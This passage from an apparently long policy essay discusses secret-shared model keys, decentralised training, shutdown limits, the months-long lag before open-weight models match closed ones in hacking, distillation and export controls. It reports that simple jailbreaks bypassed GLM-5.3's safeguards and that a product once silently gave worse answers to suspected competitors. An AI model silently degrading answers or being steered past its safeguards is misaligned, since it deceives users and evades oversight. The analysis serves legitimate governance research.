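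Outsiders could still test such a model by sending it prompts. A filter would have to go where text enters or leaves the model, because the operators of the middle stages handle only lists of numbers. Whoever runs the first and last stages could see and refuse harmful requests, much as an ordinary host does. If users ran those stages on their own computers, nobody else could easily filter their requests.

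### Keys held jointly

The remaining arrangement leaves the model whole and divides the key. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

y = 7 + 3x

and gives out the points on it at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two people can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which stops a share from giving hints.) To require five people instead of two, the designer uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

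ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, uses this kind of method to protect the backup of a key that the security of those names depends on. Seven people around the world hold shares, and any five can help restore the key. Joint keys for AI models are still a proposal. The nine universities would each store an encrypted copy of the model, and no copy could start until five universities had contributed their shares.

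If each university again has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that a thief gets at least five shares is about 0.09%, compared with a 61% chance of a leak if all nine hold full copies. Requiring more shares makes theft harder but also makes it more likely that absences will stop the system. In the table, each university also has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the group needs the key.

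| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that too few members are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | One in a billion |
| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | One in a billion | 61% |

Splitting the model itself involves the same compromise. If each university ran a different ninth, a thief would need all nine pieces, but a power cut at any one of them would stop everybody. If they instead split it into three stages and ran three copies of each, the chance of a thief getting all three stages would be about 2%, and the chance of an outage about 0.3%.

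The 0.09% figure, however, applies only to the key, not to a model in use. A machine needs the decrypted weights to answer a question. If all nine universities are running copies in enclaves, a thief who breaks one enclave gets the whole model without the key, so the chance of a leak is 61% again. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted or divided, but Long and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive at this scale. Joint keys are therefore good for guarding a stored backup and for deciding whether copies may keep running. A group that also wants to hide the weights from its own members has to split the model or keep the running copies in guarded buildings.

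### When operators fail together

These calculations assume that failures at different universities are independent. In practice, all nine might run the same software to manage their shares. If there were a 1% chance of a flaw in that software that exposed every share at once, the chance of losing the key would rise from 0.09% to about 1.1%, roughly twelve times as much. With nine full copies, the same flaw would raise the chance of a leak only from 61% to 62%. Weaknesses that the operators have in common therefore account for a larger proportion of the remaining risk in designs that look safer when failures are assumed to be independent.

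The universities could reduce the risk of a common failure by using software from different suppliers. But a regulator that checks software by its fingerprint would then have to inspect and approve several programs instead of one, and a mistake in any of them might let an operator escape the rule.

Operators can also work together on purpose. If one company secretly controlled four of the nine members, it would need only one more share, and the chance that at least one of the other five was compromised would be 41%. In a network that anyone can join, one person can pose as hundreds of members. Five genuine members might also agree to steal a valuable model, and a threshold of five would not stop them. If five of the universities are in the same country, its government might be able to order them all to hand over their shares. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of safety unless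 the members have different owners, suppliers and governments.

### Training without a large site

Dividing a model among many machines can also weaken control, because regulators rely on large data centres being hard to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two cases that people often confuse: distributed training, where one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and decentralised training, where many contributors pool their machines with no central coordinator.

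Distributed training already works well. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites, although it expects companies to build larger single sites first. Inspectors would have to visit more buildings, but there would still be only one company to question and, if necessary, fine.

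Decentralised training has to work over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights over these connections with ordinary methods would take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent sending data. Newer methods let each participant train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of what changed, but the resulting model is somewhat worse. With one such method, going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power.

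Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used such a method to train a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, in what they called the largest collaborative run of its kind. Anyone could join, but they needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. Every participant held the full model, and the team published the weights. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

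In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split a model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages so that people could take part with a single consumer graphics card. Over 40 days, 330 machines trained it at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional run on H100 chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the work. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports testing the same general approach on a model with 100 billion weights, using 48 rented chips in five American data centres. The run reached about 65% of the speed of a conventional data centre, but the team stopped it after two days because of the cost, long before the model was useful.

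The table lists estimates of the computing used in each run, most of them based on the usual formula of six operations per weight per token. INTELLECT-1 was an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect, which chose the participants.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Participants | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 20 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
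| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 rented chips | 6.6 × 10^20 |

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly a thousand times as many as training Covenant-72B. That is the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, though the leading models of late 2026 have probably used more. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that decentralised runs were growing about twentyfold a year and frontier runs fivefold. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers could find enough chips this decade.

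Regulators could have trouble well before then. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest pool of donated computing so far. Epoch AI estimates that a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU's higher threshold. Regulators might have no large building to inspect or single company to fine.

A public training run that advertises for volunteers is easy to find, but a secret one split among several cloud companies would be harder to detect now that the machines need so little contact with each other. Those training INTELLECT-1 synchronised once every 38 minutes, so a cloud company looking for the constant traffic of an ordinary training run could miss them. Kryś and colleagues add that refining a finished model suits scattered machines particularly well. But they point out that decentralised training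 still needs as many chips as before, so export controls keep much of their effect.

### Stopping the system, and leaving it

Engineers design decentralised networks to keep running when any member suddenly drops out, so a court order against any one member wouldn't stop them either. In Avraham and colleagues' system, the programs that direct the work check about every 30 seconds which machines are online and route work around those that have gone offline. To halt a model split across machines, the authorities would have to stop every copy of at least one stage and prevent anybody from restoring it from a backup. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem, and note that people who build decentralised AI recognise it but have no clear solution.

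In practice, Pluralis could have stopped the Pluralis-8B run at any time, because it ran the first and last stages on its own cloud machines, as well as the program that admitted newcomers and the services that saved the state of the model. Those saved states presumably also gave the company all the weights, although no contributor had the full set. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues found no training system that was fully decentralised, although some developers were aiming for one.

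Joint keys allow a more deliberate stop. If every copy needs a new key each day, and five of the nine universities must approve it, five refusals will shut down all the copies within a day. That may be too slow in an emergency, so the group could let fewer than five members order a 48-hour pause, which would lapse unless five voted to extend it. If one member could order a pause, and each had a 10% chance of being compromised, there would be a 61% chance that somebody could pause the system maliciously. Requiring two members would lower that chance to 23%, and requiring three would lower it to 5.3%. Repairs raise a similar problem, since a safety flaw may need fixing overnight, but members may not trust anyone who can change the software that quickly. One answer is to require more votes to loosen a safeguard than to tighten it.

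Members who lose a vote may leave. A host with a full, unlocked copy can take it and ignore the rules. A member with one share of a key takes almost nothing if the others replace their shares. In the earlier example, they could add the line y = 2x, which changes the shares from 10, 13 and 16 to 12, 17 and 22 and leaves the secret at 7. Anyone who combines the old share 10 with the new share 17 gets 3 instead of 7. But five members who leave together before anyone replaces the shares can rebuild the key and start a rival network with the same model.

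A dispute on Bittensor, the blockchain network on which Covenant-72B was trained, shows why it matters who actually controls the signing keys. Three people had to manage upgrades to the network jointly, through a system that requires several signatures. Covenant AI, which developed the model, left the network in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, of in effect controlling all three and making changes whenever he liked. Dare also said that Steeves had cut off Covenant's payments from the network. Steeves responded without addressing the claims. If Dare was right, one person could make changes that were supposed to require the consent of several. Covenant AI could leave without losing its model because the weights were already public.

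Bittensor then used the same part of its network for a contest. From June to August 2026, competitors took the current best model, trained it however they liked and submitted the result, which replaced it if it predicted text measurably better. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which describes the winner, 203 of the 2,163 challenges succeeded. The final model had 8.6 billion weights and scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B.

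Covenant-72B had been trained under similar rules. A program scored the participants' contributions, checked whether they had trained on the data assigned to them, and limited how far any one of them could change the model. So a project can hold anonymous strangers to a common rule without contracts when a program can easily measure whether they followed it. The contest measured only how well a model predicted text, and its organisers documented no safety training. They could have added a safety test and rejected any challenger that failed it. But the winning weights are public, so anyone could remove the safeguards after the contest.

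## How soon withheld capability appears elsewhere

A developer can keep a model on its own servers, seal it in an enclave or divide it among nine universities, and still lose control over who can use its capabilities if another company publishes weights with the same abilities. How long these designs work therefore depends on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one.

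### Measuring the lag in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag for computer hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports tests of two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

AISI first gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years of it, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months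 older.

The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled at roughly the same point as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2.

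AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leader in hacking even then. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

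The open-weight models were much cheaper to run.

| | Full run on the network | Short task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These are the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker could buy about 70 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help only if V4-Pro sometimes completes the attack.

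AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan. The tests didn't measure the lag in biology, and their results don't predict how quickly open-weight models would match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen.

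### Behind in skill and behind in time

At first, the open-weight models seemed to have fallen well behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack it completes, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target.

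| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the final stage | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

(The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American score on ExploitBench.) Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times.

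The American models were tested with their safeguards switched off, but a criminal who signs up for a hosted American model gets the version with safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in these tests, so it may have been more useful to that criminal than a much more skilled model that refuses to help.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Mythos Preview became the first to do so. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of the paper's simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but an independent index from Epoch AI gives a similar picture of the model's skill. GLM-5.3 scored 160 for cybersecurity on that index (Mantell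 and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 162 and 165 in April. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Kimi K3's results and GLM-5.3's are compatible, because a model developer can stay the same number of months behind the leaders and still fall further behind in skill when the leaders improve faster. Kimi K3 appeared three months after the closed models had improved sharply. At that point, a rival with a steady lag of four or five months would also have looked far behind.

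A lag of a given number of months is more dangerous when progress is faster, because it means a larger gap in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research group METR, which estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the length doubled every 2.75 months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about three.

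### Why the figures differ

Outside hacking, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. An earlier edition of the comparison found a lag of three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different general index and found a shorter lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the beginning of December. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. By 3 December, Raschka put the gap at 93 days, although neither model had changed.

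The gap grew because Raschka's second method adds a day to it every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Barry counts the same way in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the spring to October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the lag from release to release was closer to four or five months. A hospital that wants to know how long it has before criminals can download a new capability needs the release-to-release figure.

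| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from early to mid-2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, models from 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months, counted to October 2026 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |

Predicting the lag from a single index is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to one set of scores in June and projected that open-weight models would catch up completely around 3 December 2026. Averaged over 18 tests, however, the lag had stayed just under five months throughout the period. On 3 December, the best closed model still led the best open-weight model on Raschka's index, by 368 points to 337.

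All these measurements start when a closed model is released, but its developer may have had the capability for months by then, so the true lag is longer than the published one. The extra time is little help to a hospital that doesn't know the capability exists, though a developer can make it useful by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### How rivals catch up

A rival can train an equally capable model independently. The leader has shown that the capability is possible, and published research may reveal some of the methods. The rival may not need a new base model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-weight base as GLM-5.2. Zhipu attributes the whole improvement to further training, including more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training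 strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two results. The access effect is that more developers can reach that level. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can reach a higher level. The developers with the most computing power therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and the access effect later brings those capabilities within reach of others. A leader can stay ahead indefinitely even if others soon match each capability it discovers.

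The access effect on its own seems too slow to explain a lag of four months. At the rate Kembery cites, the computing needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. After four months, a rival would still need

2^(−4/8.4) ≈ 72%

of the leader's computing power. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 28 months to catch up.

Rival developers have caught up using much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 (July 2025) took 5 × 10^26 operations and training Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) took 5.8 × 10^24, about 86 times fewer. The two models score nearly the same on Epoch AI's general index. The comparison is rough, since Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative, and xAI, Grok's developer, may have used its computing power inefficiently. Steady progress in algorithms would have reduced the operations needed by only about 40% over those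 months, so most of the difference must come from something else.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may help explain how withheld capability appears elsewhere. The copier pays only for the answers and the training, because the stronger model's developer has already paid to discover how to answer well. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

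The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

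Kimi K3 shows how hard this is to settle. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits, since Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests and the copied answers would contain little about them. That is plausible, but Moonshot could have used the public version for less than three weeks, because Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was unavailable for much of the time before Kimi K3's launch on 16 July. Moonshot might have copied older models instead, or trained Kimi K3 on fewer hacking tasks. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that are subject to export controls, which would be another reason for its progress.

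GLM-5.3 is some evidence against the strongest version of the American claim. It could build complete attacks within about five months of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had made Mythos Preview available only to selected defenders, so there were fewer outputs to copy. If Zhipu's account is right, GLM-5.3 learned the skill through practice. Restricting distillation can probably lengthen the lag, but not by enough to make the other routes unimportant.

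Someone could also steal the weights, which would reduce the lag to almost nothing. A thief could even get a model before its release. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways to attack a developer's security, from bribing an employee to breaking into a data centre. One defence is to strictly limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes a little over two hours to send at a billion bits per second, but about three months at a million. The model's written answers can still get through because they take up far less space.

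How widely a theft spreads the capability would depend on who stole the model. A government would have good reasons to keep a stolen leading model secret, while a criminal might sell it and an activist might publish it. Only publication would make the model open-weight, but in all three cases society would lose its power to govern the stolen copy.

### What a few months are worth

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments cannot keep a capability rare for long when the cost of reproducing it keeps falling, because they would have to monitor smaller and smaller amounts of computing. She proposes that they use the buffer to prepare society for the capability instead. AISI makes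 a similar point about hacking and calls the lag "preparation time".

The value of the buffer depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new model can exploit certain flaws, and that defenders halve their exposure to it every three months, for example by repairing half of the flawed systems that remain. After t months, the share still exposed is

2^(−t/3)

The defenders' exposure is down to about 40% after four months and about 20% after seven. The following table compares them with slower defenders, who need a year to halve their exposure. Both rates of decline are invented.

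| Length of the buffer | Still exposed, halving every 3 months | Still exposed, halving every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 63% | 89% |
| 4 months | 40% | 79% |
| 7 months | 20% | 67% |
| 10 months | 10% | 56% |

Three extra months help the fast defenders a lot, but even ten months leave the slow ones with more than half of their systems exposed. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, makes this comparison with real organisations, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If the fast defenders hear of the capability two months after its release, a four-month buffer leaves 63% of their systems exposed instead of 40%.

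The share of systems still exposed doesn't measure the damage, because attackers can look for unrepaired systems. A buffer also helps only if a defence exists. A software company can usually repair a flaw once somebody finds it, but developing a vaccine, making it and giving it to billions of people takes far longer than four months.

### Nature or policy

Part of the lag is outside anyone's control. Once engineers know that something is possible, some of them will work out how to do it, and the necessary computing power gets cheaper. The rest depends on decisions by governments, which influence which developers get chips, and by leading companies, which decide how well to guard their weights and how many answers to sell to one customer. A rival that has caught up then decides whether to publish.

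The last decision, whether to release the weights, can be separated from the others. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it finished its safety checks. Neither company had to release them. If both had kept the models on their own servers, more companies would still have had the capability, but the public would not have had copies that nobody could withdraw.

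Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how much this choice matters. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Chinese companies had kept their recent models closed, the lag would have been about six months instead of three, assuming that Ergo owed nothing to the Chinese models and that no other company would have published something better. For the fast defenders described above, the extra three months would halve the remaining exposure.

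The premise therefore holds for hacking and general ability at present, if "soon" means two to seven months. Policy could probably lengthen that lag, though nothing in the evidence suggests it could do so indefinitely. The designs for structured access can keep the newest capability under control for as long as the leaders stay ahead, but each capability eventually spreads beyond that control.

### What restrictions could reach

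The most direct way to lengthen the lag is to ban publishing dangerous model weights. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews would be ineffective unless a government could also ban the open-weight models that fail them. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. The commentary replies that opponents of gun control make the same argument.

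Peng is right about weights that are already public. A ban could work only before publication, while the developer has the only copies, and only on developers within the law's reach. As long as the best open-weight models are Chinese, an American ban would remove models like Ergo and leave better ones available. The strongest argument for a ban is that American companies might otherwise take the lead in open weights later. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web reports that even the White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews have so far covered certain closed models but no open ones.

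Export law has the same difficulty. A US rule from January 2025 controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but not open-weight ones, as the law firm King & Spalding noted. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a US order, a letter informing the company that it needed a licence. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. Harvard Law Review notes that lawyers have not settled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

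Within days of that order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. Lawfare calls this the market's reply, although Zhipu must have trained the model well before the order. Foreign customers who had lost access to a hosted American model could now download a weaker Chinese one, which the US government could not recall.

The US government could require a licence for publishing American weights, but the developer would have to vet everyone who wanted a copy. According to a commentary in Just Security, this would destroy the core of open access. The loss would be considerable. AISI lists benefits of open weights that a hosted model can't fully replace, including private use, a model that no supplier can change or discontinue, and some kinds of safety research. Some people also value open weights as a check on the power of the few companies that host the leading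 models.

Another commentary in Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can still help after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the hardware for running large models. At one byte each, GLM-5.3's 700 billion weights would take up 700 gigabytes, too much for a home computer. But they would fit on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cloud companies could refuse to host a banned model for the public, which would keep it from most casual users. To stop an organised gang, they would have to know what each customer was running on its rented chips, or identify the customer as a criminal.

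### China's undecided position

China's decision on whether to keep publishing weights would affect the lag most. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance development and security. Some listeners took President Xi Jinping's call for "open source and openness" in a July 2026 speech as a promise to keep publishing weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was that AI must remain secure and controllable, and Chinese policy has long insisted on development and security together.

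Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Officials also had reasons to welcome the releases. Open-weight models bring Chinese technology into businesses around the world and undercut expensive American services. They also suit developers that are short of chips, because customers run the models on their own machines.

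Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this. The government already monitors the platforms on which people would have to organise, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would change it. When he wrote in August, the joint British and American tests had found the best Chinese models well behind in hacking. GLM-5.3 has since made that finding less reassuring, and anyone can use it to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one.

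## Who holds the control that remains

Hosted models, sealed copies and jointly held keys all leave somebody able to cut users off. Critics object that this defeats the purpose of wide access. Many people want wide access so that nobody has to depend on a company or a government for AI, and users still depend on a company that can end their access at will.

### The permissioned frontier

Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading AI research only if a few private companies let them. In 2026, Anthropic had a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers protested the secrecy, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. He contrasts AI with the early internet, which telecom and computing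 companies had strong incentives to close off. Vint Cerf helped to develop open protocols for connecting networks, Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it, and people then built whole industries without asking permission.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, shares the worry. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he accepts that AI's risks are real, but points out that there were also real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed the US National Security Agency's surveillance. Barak thinks the loss of freedom was still not worth it. He wants no company, government or AI system to have a monopoly on intelligence. He also warns that a society may be unable to reach a decentralised future by centralised means, just as bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian rule. That would be a problem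 for proposals that companies keep control for now and share it later.

Konwinski and Barak object to who holds control and on what terms, but neither wants to publish everything. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, access to the best models and enough computing power to work at the frontier, though he concedes that it would not match the largest companies' budgets. Barak supports safeguards, provided that people judge them by evidence.

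### Permissions, claims and immunities

Shevlane answers this kind of objection with a distinction from Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century legal theorist. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it, but no power over how anyone else uses it. Having the model does not help them stop a neighbour who uses it for fraud. Shevlane also doubts that publishing a technology spreads power evenly. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to arrest people. Similarly, an employee who downloads software for monitoring workers cannot use it on the boss.

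These points are right, but they don't address the critics' reason for valuing a download, which is that nobody can take it away. Hohfeld called this kind of protection an "immunity". The table adapts three of his terms to AI.

| What the user has | Who can end it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A permission | The operator, for any reason its terms allow | An ordinary account |
| A claim | The operator, but only for reasons an outside body accepts | A law or a contract |
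| An immunity | Nobody | In practice, a downloaded copy |

If "access" means an immunity, nobody can end a person's access to a model, and that includes society. Access then logically conflicts with control, and no design can remove the trade-off. A claim is compatible with all four governing powers, because society can still cut off a user when it has a good enough reason. How much these designs give up depends on who could manage with a claim and who needs an immunity.

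### Where refused users go

Gomes makes the more practical objection that people move to places with less oversight when a service refuses them. If many people do this, restricting access leads to the loss of control it was meant to prevent.

The evidence for this is mixed. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that people evade chip controls, but not what they do when they lose access to a model. Gomes also cites the growth of Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and of programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run models on home computers. But use of hosted chatbots also grew enormously in those years, so people may have downloaded models because they were good and free, not because anyone had denied them access to other models.

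In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools that their organisation had banned. This figure counts organisations, not employees, and it combines suspicion with proof. Many of the best-known public tools also run on their providers' servers, so an employee who secretly uses ChatGPT escapes the employer's oversight but remains subject to OpenAI's.

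The recall of Fable 5 in June 2026, two months after Gomes's paper, would make a better test. Customers lost a leading model overnight, and Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 within days. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to start preferring Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". A researcher could check this forecast by comparing downloads of these models by companies that had relied on Fable and by similar companies that had not.

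Even a little displacement could matter, though. Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model and its safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten succeed. The operator then cuts off all 1,000. Some of them download a weaker model without safeguards, and 20% of those succeed. If 50 people switch, there are ten successes again, so the restriction backfires if more than 5% of the attackers move. (These numbers are invented, and many determined attackers would have chosen a downloaded model in the first place.)

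Gomes expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users visible to auditors, although people determined to evade oversight would still leave. So, as far as the evidence supports it, the displacement argument is a stronger reason to make hosted access cheap and hard to lose than to publish weights, because auditors cannot see how people use published weights either, unless the chips can check that use.

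### Referees and rulebooks

The company that runs an AI model's servers has to operate the filters and close accounts, but somebody else could decide what counts as misuse and hear appeals. Shevlane compares this to the sale of alcohol, where the shop checks the customer's age and the law sets the limit. Governments or independent civil society bodies could set the standards for access. Shevlane also imagines a "GitHub for structured access", a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities.

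In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez propose new nonprofit institutions as a middle course between secrecy and unrestricted release. These institutions would do their own frontier research, train policymakers, and give trusted researchers a secure way to study the internals of closed models. They cite patents as a precedent, because inventors get temporary protection in return for explaining their inventions publicly. They also cite medicine, where the company that develops a drug is not the only judge of whether it works. Outside testing of AI does not yet have that independence, because the companies choose the testers, decide what they may study, and can end their access.

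*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar principle for model releases, in which a risk assessment, rather than ideology or commercial pressure, determines how open each model is.

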